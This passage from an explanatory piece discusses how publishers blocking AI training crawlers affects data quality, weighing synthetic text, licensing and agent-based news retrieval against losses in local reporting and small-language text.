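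Macpherson and Tumadóttir argue that closing off content lowers the quality of training data, because owners are more likely to hold back their more valuable texts. Longpre and colleagues' figures fit this, since restrictions were several times more common among the largest sources than across the data sets as a whole. Others argue that developers can make up the loss by choosing better from what is left, buying licences, and using synthetic text, which one model writes to train another. Fan and colleagues' near tie supports this for general knowledge, where a topic such as photosynthesis is explained on thousands of pages and losing the best hundred changes little.

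Synthetic text can add any number of explanations and exercises, but it can't add facts that the model writing it never learned. For example, a model can't report the results of a drug trial that appeared only in a closed journal. A licence can supply those results for training, although new deals are increasingly for live access instead.

Losing recent news from training data matters less than it seems, because an agent can fetch the news when it needs it. This doesn't work if the same publishers block the agent or charge it for access.

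Local reporting is harder to replace. Fan and colleagues found that news hardly mattered, but they tested their models on changes to Wikipedia articles, claims by American politicians and facts from Reuters, all of which concern events that many outlets cover. Such a test would miss a planning dispute that only one weekly newspaper reported, and nobody else is likely to have republished the story. If that newspaper also blocks web archives and then closes, there may be no copy left to license.

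Small languages have the same problem across every subject. Apertus drew on 1,811 languages and lost a smaller share of its text outside English, which suggests that fewer non-English sites have opted out. But each refusal can matter far more in a small language. Ten large news sites, including the BBC and The New York Times, made up well under a thousandth of Fan and colleagues' collection, while in a language with 200 websites, a single daily newspaper might supply a fifth of all the text. Paying to collect new material can help. Common Crawl highlights a 2026 project that built the largest validated collection of African text and speech.
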